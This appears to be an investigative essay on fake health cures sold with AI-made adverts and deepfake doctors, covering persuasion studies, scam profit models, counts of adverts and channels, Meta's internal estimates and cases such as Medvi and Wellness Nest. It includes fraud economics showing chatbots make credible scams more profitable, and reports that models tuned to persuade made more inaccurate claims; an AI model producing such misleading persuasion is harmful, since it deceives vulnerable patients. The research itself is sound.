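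Personalisation might give AI an edge, since a model can rewrite a pitch for each reader at almost no cost, but the evidence conflicts. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent was given the participant's age, sex, education and similar details. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would move towards its side by 81% compared with a human opponent (margin of error 26% to 161%). Without them, it did about as well as a person.

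*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Tailoring the argument to the individual moved opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, worked much better. The more persuasive versions also made more inaccurate claims, which would matter to an honest campaigner but not to a seller of fake cures.

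The larger study deserves more weight because of its size and its range of models and subjects. The two studies measured opinions differently and gave the models different kinds of personal information, though, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A person's view on school uniforms also differs from her hope that something will stop her pain, and knowing that a reader has arthritis may help a supplement advert far more than knowing her age helps a political argument. But the platform's software already does much of this matching by choosing who sees which advert, so tailoring the wording adds less.

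Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation with a model changed opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than reading a fixed message from it. This suggests that sellers may gain most after a customer clicks on the advert, when a chatbot answers the customer's doubts.

None of these persuasion studies measured sales. They recorded stated agreement or ratings, and people often don't buy what they say they would. The romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues came closest, because volunteers installed an app, but the app was free. The missing test would show one group a fake doctor and another group an ordinary advert for the same product, then count the orders. Running it with a fake cure would be unethical, but a harmless product would work.

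Sellers gain from an AI-made advert even if it sells only as well as one with actors, because it costs less to make.

### Do crude adverts filter out sceptics?

Some of the fakes are absurd. The Medicare advertisers in CCDH's study used a deepfake of the cartoon character Bart Simpson to endorse government benefits. According to a well-known argument, obvious nonsense can be profitable.

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that scammers benefit from using a notorious story, such as the promise of a share of a Nigerian fortune. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but replying to people takes time. A credible email would bring replies from many people who would become suspicious later and never pay. An absurd one discourages them at the start, so the scammer spends his time on the most gullible.

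The reasoning fits one line:

**profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]**

Suppose a scammer's message reaches N people, and a share d of them would eventually pay. A share t of these payers reply, and each reply earns the scammer G. A share f of everyone else also reply, and each of those replies costs the scammer C in wasted effort. A more credible message raises both t and f. When d is tiny, almost everyone who gets the message would never pay, so even a small rise in f can cost the scammer more than the extra payers bring in.

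For a capsule seller who answers enquiries by message, the result depends heavily on C. Suppose that a credible advert brings 1,500 enquiries and 150 buyers, and a crude one brings 200 enquiries and 100 buyers. Each buyer is worth $42, as before. These numbers are again invented, and the cost of conversation here applies to every enquiry, including those that end in a sale. The table gives what remains before advertising costs:

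| Cost of each conversation | Credible advert | Crude advert |
|---|---|---|
| $6 (an hour of a worker's time) | loses $2,700 | earns $3,000 |
| 50 cents (five minutes) | earns $5,550 | earns $4,100 |
| 10 cents (a chatbot) | earns $6,150 | earns $4,180 |

The crude advert is more profitable only if a conversation costs more than about $1.60, or 16 minutes of a worker's time at $6 an hour. Herley's argument therefore fits frauds that take hours or weeks of human attention per victim. If a chatbot can hold an hour-long conversation for 10 cents, the credible advert is more profitable for those frauds too, and the fraudster has a reason to contact cautious people he would once have avoided.

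Paying for views further weakens the case for crude adverts. Emailing sceptics cost almost nothing, but a seller on Facebook pays 1 cent for each viewer, including sceptics who scroll past. Once the $5,000 spent on advertising is included, the crude advert loses money in every row of the table, while the credible one makes a profit if conversations cost 50 cents or less.

Herley offered a model, not measurements of what scammers earn, and a bad advert may be careless rather than strategic. When each version costs a few dollars, a seller has little reason to check them all before they run, so a cartoon character endorsing Medicare may have gone unchecked.

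One part of the filtering argument still holds after automation. Many fake cures sell through an ordinary website, where nobody has to chat with the customer. Sceptics cost these sellers money when they buy, have second thoughts and ask the bank for a chargeback, and no chatbot can lower the bank's fee. Crude adverts might keep some of these buyers away, but the saving looks small. Refunds came to less than a tenth of sales in the leaked pharmacy accounts, whereas the crude advert in the example loses a third of its buyers.

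## How large is the trade in AI-made fake cures?

If AI has made fake cures cheaper to advertise, there should be more adverts for them. Several groups have published very large counts since 2024, but they counted adverts, accounts, followers or views because none of them could observe sales. Many of the adverts they counted may not have involved AI.

### Adverts on Facebook and Google

The largest count is in *Clickbait Cures* (2026), a report by the non-profit policy group Reset Tech. *Clickbait Cures* counts 350,549 Facebook adverts from 22,320 pages and 2,073 Google adverts, all for 390 supplements on sale in the EU. The vast majority ran between 2023 and early 2026. The adverts promised to cure illnesses such as diabetes and psoriasis. Regulators and consumer organisations had already flagged 76 of the products as illegal, unsafe or harmful.

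The team began in 2024 with about 20 products. It searched Meta's public Ad Library for slogans that sellers had translated and reused, such as "Why are the pharmacies silent?" Sellers later varied their wording, so the team switched to product names, which the library's search can detect on packaging in pictures. It also looked through all of each advertiser's other ads and added products that shared advertisers and shops with those on the list.

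This method misses most video adverts, including many that might show deepfake doctors, because the product's name often appears in neither the text nor a still picture. The Google figure is even less reliable, because Google's archive allows searches by advertiser or website but not by an advert's wording, and the researchers saw YouTube adverts that they could not then find in it. The much smaller Google total therefore doesn't show that Google has a much smaller problem.

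The Facebook adverts had a combined reach of almost 878 million. Reset Tech got this figure by adding up the number of different people who saw each advert, so someone who saw forty different adverts counts forty times. Hungary, with fewer than 10 million people, accounts for 110 million of the total. Someone who saw the same advert ten times counts only once, so the total is not a count of views either. The average advert reached about 2,500 people.

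Reset Tech reports that since 2025 sellers have increasingly used AI-made pictures of wounds and amputations, fake news presenters and deepfake doctors, which it saw little of in earlier years. It gives examples but no count, and it did not test the adverts for AI. Sellers were already faking endorsements by other means, such as stolen photographs and crude edits that put a product in a doctor's hand. The adverts' text named about 350 public figures, at least 230 of them medical professionals.

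Bouchaud, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *A Pill Hard To Swallow*, searched in a different way for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They started with more than 450 million adverts shown in the EU since August 2023 and kept any text that at least five different pages had published. Within those texts they searched for words such as "diabetes" and "prostatitis". This produced more than 46,000 health scam adverts, which Meta had delivered 292 million times. Their figures for each condition add up as follows:

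| Subject of the adverts | Adverts | Times delivered | Average per advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 7,598 | 96.5 million | 12,700 |
| Erections and penis size | 4,937 | 66.2 million | 13,400 |
| Prostate | 25,803 | 49.5 million | 1,900 |
| Joints | 2,637 | 43.5 million | 16,500 |
| Parasites | 3,164 | 18.6 million | 5,900 |
| Diabetes | 2,480 | 17.7 million | 7,100 |

Bouchaud and colleagues use "delivered" and "reach" interchangeably, so the 292 million is probably another sum of reach and not a number of views.

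The number of adverts is a poor guide to how many people saw them. A single pitch about a tomato trick for the prostate accounts for 15,945 adverts, a third of the total, but less than 1% of deliveries. Reset Tech later found 36,543 adverts that mentioned prostatitis, nearly four times as many as Bouchaud and colleagues found, yet their reach was only 15% higher. The two groups searched differently, so the difference between their counts is not a trend, but it suggests that sellers can run many more adverts without reaching many more people. The collections also cover some of the same months and countries, so adding them would count some adverts twice.

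Duplicate text cannot show whether a person or a model wrote it. Bouchaud and colleagues mention deepfakes only as examples, including a fake France 24 report in which the microbiologist Didier Raoult appears to discuss parasites. Their method could become less effective as sellers use more AI, because a search for duplicates would miss a seller who has a model write a different text for each page. The sellers that Reset Tech followed varied their wording more after 2024, though they may have done so mainly to avoid removal.

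The security company Bitdefender found more than 1,000 deepfake videos advertising more than 40 supplements in 2024, according to The Record. This is a minimum, and without a count of the other adverts it doesn't show AI's share.

### Accounts that post for free

The evidence about AI is much better for ordinary accounts than for paid adverts. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, covers 232 Facebook accounts that post AI-made health content in English or Spanish and have 81.5 million followers between them. About 36% published videos of AI-made doctors, and others posed as grandparents or healers. Many sent followers to shops selling supplements, guides or books.

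The team judged whether content was AI-made by looking for visible watermarks and common flaws, such as impossible figures and unreadable text. In one video, Google's Gemini also detected the hidden watermark that Google's tools add. These checks miss well-made fakes. The researchers found some accounts in their own feeds and others by searching among the followers of those accounts, so the sample can't show what share of health accounts on Facebook are AI-made. The follower total also counts people more than once if they follow several of the accounts.

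Maldita.es' *YouTube's fake doctors* (2026) covers 1,046 channels in 33 languages. Together, the channels had published more than 96,400 videos and had almost 1.84 billion views and 23.7 million subscribers. Maldita.es explains how it collected the data but not how it decided that a channel was AI-made, although YouTube had labelled some of the videos. One channel, run by a "Dr Richard Ben", promised in a video's preview image that all cancer would disappear within 24 hours. The video only discussed habits that might prevent cancer, and it got more than 430,000 views in under three months.

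The highest view counts per account come from Instagram. The 25 invented doctors in Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) together had 3.6 million followers and 397 million views. One video, about dissolving kidney stones with coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice, had more than 49 million views. Several accounts had over 200 times as many views as followers, so Instagram must have been recommending their videos to people who didn't follow them.

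Not all of these accounts sell anything. Maldita.es found that 64% of the Instagram doctors promoted products, and Factchequeado's *Doctors, quacks, and healers* (2026) puts the share at 82% among the 50 Spanish-language Instagram accounts it covers. On TikTok, Science Feedback found that most accounts with AI-made doctors did not openly sell anything, though several had enough followers to qualify for payments from the platform.

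In *This is Medical Advice*, Sumter followed 150 YouTube channels that give AI-made medical advice to older people and estimates that medical videos can earn up to $10–20 per thousand views. For a successful channel, *a* in the profit formula therefore becomes income of 1–2 cents per view, whereas the invented campaign pays 1 cent per view. One channel, featuring an invented surgeon called Claire Whitmore, had 7 million views in its first six months. At those rates it would have earned $70,000–140,000, before any sales of its $89 e-book.

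The same rates applied to all 1.84 billion views of the YouTube channels would give $18–37 million. The real figure is almost certainly lower, because many channels won't qualify for payments and few will earn the highest rate. Some of these accounts make money from views alone, so a count of the accounts overstates the number of people selling cures.

### Meta's own estimates

Meta has far more data on its adverts than any outside researcher. In late 2024 it projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, according to Reuters articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. In another internal document, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, those with clear signs of fraud. These adverts brought in about $7 billion a year.

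Meta's spokesman called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. He said the company later found that the true figure was lower, but declined to give it. The estimate may well be too high, but it is still better evidence than an unexplained denial because Meta made it to plan its own spending on safety.

Meta's estimate of 15 billion scam adverts a day also covers investment scams, fake shops, illegal casinos and sexual services, and the share for health products is unknown. Even if everyone in Reset Tech's 878 million had seen each advert five times, that would make 4.4 billion views over about three years. Meta's platforms would show that many scam adverts in seven hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Meta's covers the whole world and every kind of scam. The gap could mean that health is a small part of the problem or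 that researchers have found only a small part of the health adverts.

These advertisers' spending is similarly uncertain, because Meta does not publish it for the EU. Horwitz's test adverts cost at most 1.5 cents for each person they reached, and the Medicare adverts cost about 5.8 cents a view. At those prices, the 878 million would have cost advertisers between $13 million and $51 million.

### Losses and injuries

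Official figures for fraud losses begin well before 2023 and have risen steeply. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion in 2024, according to the FTC, and $15.9 billion in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Reported losses to social media scams were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

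These totals cover all kinds of fraud. An FTC official said in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* that investment scams made up about half of the 2025 total. If a million more Americans each lost $60 on a useless capsule, and all of them reported it, the total would rise by less than 0.4%. So a large increase in fake cures could barely change the loss figures.

The number of reports would be a more sensitive measure. The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, so another million complaints about capsules would have raised the count by a third. The number of reports was stable between 2023 and 2024, while the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. The stable count is only weak evidence against a surge in fake cures, because buyers seldom report them.

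None of the groups that counted adverts and accounts also counted injuries, but they did find products that could cause them. The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* reports that one weight-loss capsule in Reset Tech's collection contained a drug withdrawn from the American market because it raised some people's risk of heart attack and stroke. The capsule is probably ABslim, which the FDA tested and warned about in 2018, so this danger is older than generative AI.

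The other danger is that people give up treatment that works. Reset Tech found 1,221 adverts, with a combined reach of 860,000, that attacked metformin, a standard diabetes drug, or offered a supplement to replace it. Some that ran in February 2026 used the same wording as adverts from 2023, so the sellers did not need new AI-written text to make this claim.

Viewers' comments are the best evidence that anyone acts on such advice. Sumter read 15,000 comments on AI-made medical videos and found people who said they had stopped their medicines or refused new ones. A 72-year-old man with diabetes thanked the invented surgeon for a high blood pressure remedy. Three months later he wrote that he had halved his blood pressure medicine and stopped taking cholesterol-lowering statins, and that his real doctor was unhappy about it. The surgeon's videos cited 235 studies, but Sumter could confirm only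 28.

Nobody has checked these comments against medical records, and viewers who ignored the advice had less reason to write, so the comments can't give a rate of harm or show whether anyone became ill as a result. But they record decisions about treatment, which view and follower counts cannot. Cancer patients may be at greater risk. The twenty videos in Maldita.es' *100% of cancer will disappear in 24 hours* (2026) had more than 1.7 million views and 4,275 comments, and many of the commenters were desperate cancer patients or members of their families.

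### Has AI made the trade bigger?

It is unclear whether paid adverts for fake cures have become more common. Of the Facebook adverts Reset Tech found, 206,405 (59%) began running after March 2025, but by then the team was searching for many more products. Older adverts had also vanished from Meta's archive, which has to keep them for only a year after they last ran and often loses them sooner. Of the adverts that began after March 2025, 45% were already gone by March 2026. Reset Tech thinks sellers were probably about as active between 2020 and 2022, though hardly any of their adverts from those years survive. The EU's archive rules took effect in August 2023, so outsiders' records begin at about the time generative AI became widely available.

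Growth is much more likely for free videos. Of the 1,046 YouTube channels, 809 (77%) had opened since January 2025. That count excludes channels YouTube had already removed, and there could be many of them. If new channels had appeared at a steady rate for years and half of existing channels had disappeared every nine months, about three-quarters of the survivors would be under 19 months old even without growth. A steady rate is implausible, though, because until recently a seller had to hire people to produce daily videos of a realistic invented doctor. Cheap production should also matter most for free posts.

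The AI-made share of adverts has probably risen too, since Reset Tech saw the change while following the same kinds of seller for years. Nobody has measured by how much. As the tools improve, researchers who look for visible flaws will also find AI-made adverts harder to spot, so a count using the same method could fall while the true share rose.

Changes in moderation could explain much of any rise in paid adverts. In 2024 Meta estimated internally that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted some restrictions, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to 16%, according to The Pulitzer Prizes. Meta says the team was always temporary. Whatever the reason for disbanding it, the share halved and then nearly doubled within about a year, much faster than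 the cost of making adverts could plausibly have changed.

Meta had also cut safety staff by early 2023, so its checks may have weakened just as AI tools were spreading. Reset Tech has since found that Meta was removing a higher proportion of the adverts in 2026 than in 2024, but had disabled only 24% of the pages that ran them.

Rising demand for weight-loss products is a weaker explanation. New weight-loss drugs have made the subject popular, but weight-loss adverts made up only a third of the deliveries that Bouchaud and colleagues found, and prostatitis was the most advertised illness in Reset Tech's later collection. Neither group gives yearly figures for each illness, though, so weight-loss products could still account for much of any growth.

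Researchers would need Meta's own records to separate these causes, because the public archive has lost so many older adverts. They could take a random sample of health adverts from each quarter since 2021, with view counts, and identify the AI-made ones from hidden watermarks as well as visible flaws. The most useful test would then be to compare languages, because convincing AI voices and lip movements probably arrived in English before Hungarian or Bulgarian. If views of fake-cure adverts rose in each language soon after good AI video became available in it, and rose for prostate and diabetes products as well as weight loss, AI would be the most likely cause. If views rose in every language at once when Meta relaxed its checks, and views of adverts made without AI rose just as fast, looser moderation would be the more likely cause.

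## Who runs these schemes, and has AI changed that?

A count of accounts does not show how many people run them. The 1,046 YouTube channels that Maldita.es found could belong to a thousand beginners or to a handful of companies. Cheap AI might have changed who sells fake cures in three ways, and each would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What AI changes | What investigators should find |
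|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | People with little money or skill can make a convincing advert | Many unconnected sellers with no history, and amateur mistakes |
| Established networks | Groups already in the trade make more adverts, in more languages | The same products, shops and methods before and after 2023, shared templates, hired staff |
| Ordinary businesses | Firms with real products slide into fraud because a fake endorser costs almost nothing | Companies with named owners whose earlier adverts were honest |

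All three could be true of different sellers. Beginners could enter the trade long before AI, but a tenth of GlavMed's affiliates brought in most of the money. If AI has opened up the trade, more beginners should now be finding buyers, and the top affiliates' share of sales should have fallen. Testing that would take recent affiliate records like GlavMed's, and none have come to light, so the evidence has to come from the sellers that investigators have traced.

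### One shop and its promoters

In one of the best-documented cases, deepfake doctors promoted products from Wellness Nest, an American supplement company, in 2025. According to Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025), one TikTok account posted several altered videos of David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health, and eight of Duncan Selbie, a former chief executive of Public Health England. Both men had spoken at the same conference, so someone probably found them together. Another video seems to show the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich, speaking in both American and British accents. In the videos, all three talk about the menopause.

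A seller who knew the subject would be unlikely to choose an economist. The seller could be a beginner, or someone experienced who makes so many videos that nobody checks them.

The account's most popular video had more than 365,000 views. If 3 in 10,000 viewers bought a $60 product, as in the invented campaign, and the promoter earned a 30–40% commission, as in the leaked pharmacy accounts, the promoter would have made about $2,000–2,600 from the video. A beginner could make that much from one lucky video, but would need many more like it to earn a living. This account's other videos did less well, and TikTok banned the account after Full Fact got in touch.

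Many of the accounts had links to Wellness Nest's shop, some with what look like referral codes, which tell a shop whom to pay for a sale. Full Fact could not confirm that the codes belonged to a formal affiliate programme. The company denied any connection with the accounts. It also sent Full Fact a blog post saying that it had never used AI-generated content and had strict rules for affiliates, but was too small to monitor them around the world. A company that can't monitor its affiliates is poorly placed to rule out that these accounts are among them. Wellness Nest did not answer Full Fact's questions about whether the links had produced any sales or whether it had ever dropped an affiliate over deepfakes.

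Full Fact also found a blog that claims to teach people how to earn money from Wellness Nest with deepfake videos. Wellness Nest did not say whether it knew about the blog. The blog gives some support to the newcomer explanation, since experienced sellers don't need a guide, but it doesn't show that any reader made money.

By early 2026 the promoters had switched from using well-known doctors and celebrities in their videos to using unknown experts. *Fake Doctors on Social Media*, a brief by the Polish fact-checking organisation Pravda Association, covers at least 30 profiles in countries including Poland, Italy, Germany, France, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom. The profiles promoted shilajit, a mineral resin, and sent viewers to Wellness Nest. The same person often appeared under several names and nationalities.

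The brief doesn't explain the change, but an invented expert has one clear advantage for the seller, which is that there are no colleagues, employer or family to report the fake. In Taylor-Robinson's case, a colleague alerted him, his university and his children complained to TikTok, and a health charity contacted Full Fact for him. The seller gives up the use of a real doctor's reputation, but that may matter little to viewers who had never heard of the doctor.

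The Pravda Association calls the profiles an organised network that leads back to a Vietnamese e-commerce company. The evidence linking the shop, Wellness Nest, to Vietnam is fairly good. The American company that runs it appears to have close ties to a Vietnamese firm, Pati Group, and the shop's payment details and the administrators of its Facebook group also point to Vietnam. But none of this shows who made the 30 profiles. According to the brief, their makers most probably worked on commission.

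Profiles that share a face may not belong to one network, because promoters copy one another. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) describes 18 TikTok accounts with AI-made doctors, all found within a few hours. Some had the same profile picture or nearly the same name. The article cites the news outlet Indicator as reporting that people in this business often copy scripts or whole videos from each other. The 30 European profiles could therefore be the work of one team or of 30 people using the same material.

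If affiliates did make the profiles, the case fits both the newcomer and the network explanation, because an established business could run the shop while people new to the trade promote it. AI would then have changed only the promotion, by letting someone who speaks no Polish and knows no doctors publish advice that appears to come from a Polish doctor.

### An eye specialist impersonated since 2022

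Sellers were already using the identities of some of the doctors in AI-made adverts before realistic AI video was cheap. Chen's report for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*, describes the case of Da-Wen Lu, one of Taiwan's leading glaucoma specialists. In 2022 sellers used his identity to promote eye drops that supposedly cured almost every eye disease. In March 2026 sellers made several AI-edited versions of him to promote supplements for the heart and dry eyes.

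Many of the products that Lu's patients brought to his clinic had labels listing factories in the Chinese provinces of Guizhou and Guangdong. Lu says the same product often appears in many fake online shops, each with different deepfake videos, and he takes this as a sign of a highly organised operation. The FactCheck Center looked up three shops that sold the same products in his name. Two had web addresses registered in China and one in Arizona, and all three owners had hidden their identities.

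That is suggestive, but it doesn't identify the sellers. A label shows where a product was supposedly made, and a seller in any country can order goods from a Chinese factory. Chen also treats the shops' one-year registrations as typical of disposable scam sites, but many honest site owners also register for a year at a time. Three shops with the same stock could belong to one owner or to three customers of one supplier.

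Chen also does not show that the sellers of 2022 and 2026 were the same people, since anyone can take a famous doctor's face from television. But the case does show that the business existed before AI supplied a more convincing advert. Sellers had already chosen Lu, a false claim about eyes and a way to deliver the goods. The chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital estimates that more than a dozen campaigns have used his name. In one, a deepfake of him offers to subsidise lozenges for lung scarring with his own money, and a deepfake newsreader reports on the product.

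The best sign of bulk production in Taiwan comes from free videos. In June 2026 the FactCheck Center and Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security analysed 74 YouTube channels that regularly posted videos of AI-made doctors. The overwhelming majority followed nearly identical production patterns, and almost two-thirds took their names from the same small set of words, such as "health" and "retirement". Several channels with Chinese names had Vietnamese, Polish or Portuguese words in their permanent identifiers. The researchers think someone may have created these channels in bulk for other countries and renamed them later.

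Fifteen of the 74 channels abruptly dropped health for subjects such as government subsidies, financial crises and wars. Someone selling a remedy would have little reason to do that, so these operators were probably earning money from views and moved to subjects that drew more of them. This is professional behaviour, but it doesn't have to come from an old fake-cure network, since people new to health may have years of experience running channels.

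### The trade behind Chinese adverts

Free channels take little money to use, but paid adverts need funding, and the clearest account of who supplies it is about China. China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to foreigners. Reuters articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes describe how that market works, based on Meta's internal documents and a study by Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired.

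Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, which earn a commission of roughly 10%. They share their accounts with smaller agencies, which deal with the advertisers, so Meta often doesn't know whose advert it is showing. Meta also gives the large agencies' accounts some protection from immediate removal.

Propellerfish described an industry of "ad optimization specialists" whom advertisers hire to create adverts for scams and banned goods and manage the campaigns. Informal sources, including loan sharks, often funded the campaigns. Advertisers also use AI to forge documents in case Meta checks their identity. Propellerfish concluded that the advertisers face little risk at home, because China's government generally doesn't interfere when the victims are abroad.

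This market weakens one argument for the newcomer explanation. Before AI, people with neither capital nor skill could already borrow the money and hire a specialist, so a lack of either was not a complete barrier. Generative AI can replace some of the specialist's work, but it doesn't pay for views, as a lender does. On this evidence, AI has made an existing service cheaper.

The intermediaries are often small. According to Fortune (2025), Meta let about 4,000 smaller Chinese agencies back onto its platforms in late 2024. They brought in $240 million a year in advertising, an average of $60,000 per agency, and about half of that money came from adverts that broke Meta's rules.

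Some advertisers were very large. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's top 200 advertisers worldwide, alongside BMW and Chanel, and Meta found that more than half of Tengze's adverts broke its rules against deceptive practices. Reuters visited the town where Tengze's headquarters was supposed to be and found that the address did not exist. Tengze's majority owner also controlled a second company, which left its offices in spring 2024 after missing rent payments. Several months later it was hiring specialists in social media advertising, preferably with experience of selling "small black goods", slang for black-market products, in Europe and America.

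A firm that disappears from its office and then recruits experienced staff fits the network explanation well. So do Meta's figures, which show that the rate of scams on its platforms falls worldwide during China's Golden Week holiday in October. A public holiday would make little difference if software ran the campaigns unattended, so the trade still depended on workers who were away for the holiday, at least when Meta noticed the pattern.

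The documents cover every kind of banned advert, so health products' share of this trade is unknown, and Reuters could not tell what Beijing Tengze advertised. Meta thought that only about a quarter of the adverts for scams and banned products on its platforms came from China. But two of the agencies through which Horwitz placed his test adverts were outside China and resold accounts from Meta's leading Chinese partners.

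### Sellers of real medicines

Weight-loss drugs are the best test of whether AI draws ordinary companies into fake endorsement, because the drugs work and demand for them is very high. Semaglutide and tirzepatide are sold under brands such as Wegovy and Zepbound. American pharmacies may make their own versions, known as compounded drugs, in certain circumstances, including shortages. The FDA does not review compounded drugs for safety or effectiveness before sale. Many patients get compounded drugs through telehealth companies, which arrange prescriptions online.

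On 16 June 2026 the FDA published 25 warning letters to telehealth companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). In each letter, the FDA alleged at least one of three violations, according to a law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading online claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026): the company put its own name on the pictured label, as if it had made the drug; it implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated the drug; or it described its pharmacy as "FDA-approved", a status that does not exist. The letters are therefore not evidence about AI-made adverts.

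One FDA letter, *Medica Weight Loss* (2026), alleges all three violations and mentions neither AI nor fake doctors. The FDA named similar violations when it announced an earlier group of 30 letters. These cases show that real companies mislead customers about weight-loss drugs, which takes only a few false sentences on a website. The letters are not evidence that cheap fake endorsers caused the problem, and they are only weak evidence against it, because the FDA was reviewing the companies' websites, not their social media adverts.

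One company, Medvi, did use fake endorsers on a large scale. Matthew Gallagher launched Medvi, a telehealth seller of compounded weight-loss drugs, from his home in Los Angeles in September 2024, with $20,000, a dozen AI tools and no employees, according to eWeek's *Man Turns $20K and AI Tools Into a $1.8B Telehealth Business* (2026). Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026) reports that it had sales of $401 million in 2025.

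The New York Times saw Medvi's accounts to verify its revenue and profits, so the sales figures are probably sound, but the $1.8 billion in the headlines is a projection for 2026. The count of two employees includes only full-time staff. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, reports that Medvi also used contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies, and that two other companies provided the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. AI wrote copy and made pictures, but it did not replace the clinical services.

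The drugs probably explain more of Medvi's growth than its AI tools do. It reported 250,000 customers by the end of 2025, or about $1,600 in sales per customer. If 3 viewers in 10,000 became customers, as in the invented campaign, each view would bring in 48 cents before the cost of medicine and care, compared with 1.8 cents for the $60 capsules. Medvi could have paid for actors and still made money. It also launched during a shortage of the drugs, when the law placed fewer limits on selling compounded versions.

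Buntz searched Meta's Ad Library for "medvi" on 3 April 2026 and found more than 5,000 active adverts, many of them from pages in the names of doctors who seem not to exist, including "Professor Albust Dongledore". Another page gave a street address in Montana that also appears not to exist. Business Insider linked a third page to an Angolan phone number and found that the page had earlier belonged to a gospel musician. After its reporters questioned Gallagher, the number of active adverts fell to about 2,800.

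Gallagher blamed affiliates, who he said accounted for "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising. He also said that the website in a February 2026 FDA letter belonged to an affiliate marketing agency, and that his own company had never received such a letter. But the FDA had addressed it to Medvi LLC.

*AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives stronger reasons for doubt. When the news site Futurism first reported on the disputed website in 2025, the website had no notice that an affiliate ran it and directed questions to Medvi's own email address. In December 2025, Medvi's main site had the same AI-made pictures of Medvi-branded bottles that the FDA objected to on the disputed site. A page on the main site still showed AI-made doctors in Medvi lab coats after Gallagher issued his denial. Affiliates may well have made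 many of the adverts, but that can't explain the pictures on Medvi's main site.

Medvi is still a poor example of an ordinary business sliding into fraud, because it used fakes from the start. Gallagher told the New York Times that the company's first website had AI-made photographs and before-and-after weight-loss pictures with swapped faces. Medvi fits the newcomer explanation better, since a founder with $20,000 outsourced the medical side and used AI for most of the rest.

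Most of what Medvi sold was also not a fake cure. A compounded semaglutide injection can contain the right drug even if the advert is dishonest. The exception is tirzepatide tablets. Harrison Dupré found a bottle of them on Medvi's site and reports that there is no evidence they help people lose weight. In November 2025 a customer who says they bought the tablets through Medvi sued a pharmacy and one of Medvi's two medical partners, arguing that digestion destroys the drug before it reaches the blood. Medvi is not a defendant.

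Other companies seem to use AI-made people in similar ways. In December 2025, 35 state attorneys general complained to Meta about firms that advertised weight-loss products with AI-made before-and-after photographs, according to Buntz. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes TikTok adverts for weight-loss trackers, AI companions and "wellness" services that feature synthetic women in tears. These are signs that the practice is spreading among businesses with a real product. But a tracking app is not a cure, and a synthetic actress alone does not make an advert fraudulent. To show that companies moved towards fraud after they began to use AI, an investigator would need to compare their adverts from before and after, and neither source does this.

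### Whom do investigators miss?

Most of these cases were discovered because a famous doctor complained, a seller made an obvious mistake or an operation grew too large to overlook. A careful person who runs one account with an invented expert gives investigators none of those leads.

An invented example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose 20 networks run 100 accounts each, and 2,000 individuals run one account each. Investigators come across 1 account in 100 by chance, and whenever they find a network's account, they trace the rest of that network. They would find about 13 of the 20 networks and only 20 of the 2,000 individuals. Of the roughly 1,300 accounts in their report, 98% would belong to networks, although networks run only half of all accounts and make up about 1% of the operators.

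Real investigators rarely trace a whole network, so the true bias is probably smaller. They may also make the opposite error and mistake unconnected people who copy each other's scripts and faces for one organisation. This could partly be the case with the 74 Taiwanese channels or the 30 European profiles. Payment records would distinguish copycats from a single organisation, since copycats have different bank accounts even when their videos show the same doctor.

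For paid adverts, the evidence points to established networks rather than newcomers. The Chinese market already had its agencies, lenders and specialists, and sellers were impersonating Lu before AI made it easy. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of these cases follows a named group from before 2023 to the present. The inference relies on the methods having stayed the same, and a newcomer who hired an experienced specialist would also use those methods.

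Newcomers are more likely to matter among affiliates and free accounts, where production was the main cost. The guide to earning money from Wellness Nest and the odd choice of faces are both consistent with this. Because the way investigators find people is biased, there could be many times more newcomers than they have documented. Many may earn almost nothing, as the median affiliate did at GlavMed.

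The idea that AI turns honest businesses into sellers of fake cures has the least support. Medvi used fakes from its first website, and the FDA's June letters are about something else. The idea may still prove right for supplement companies, which rely more on persuasion than sellers of weight-loss injections do, but nobody has documented an honest supplement company that changed in this way.

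## Does checking who buys the adverts reduce the fraud?

The platforms often know no more than investigators do about who is behind an advert. A customer can buy most adverts on Facebook or Instagram with just an ordinary user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If Meta bans a seller who gave a false name, he can sign up again under another one. Advertiser verification is meant to prevent this by having the platform check an advertiser's legal identity before it runs any of his adverts.

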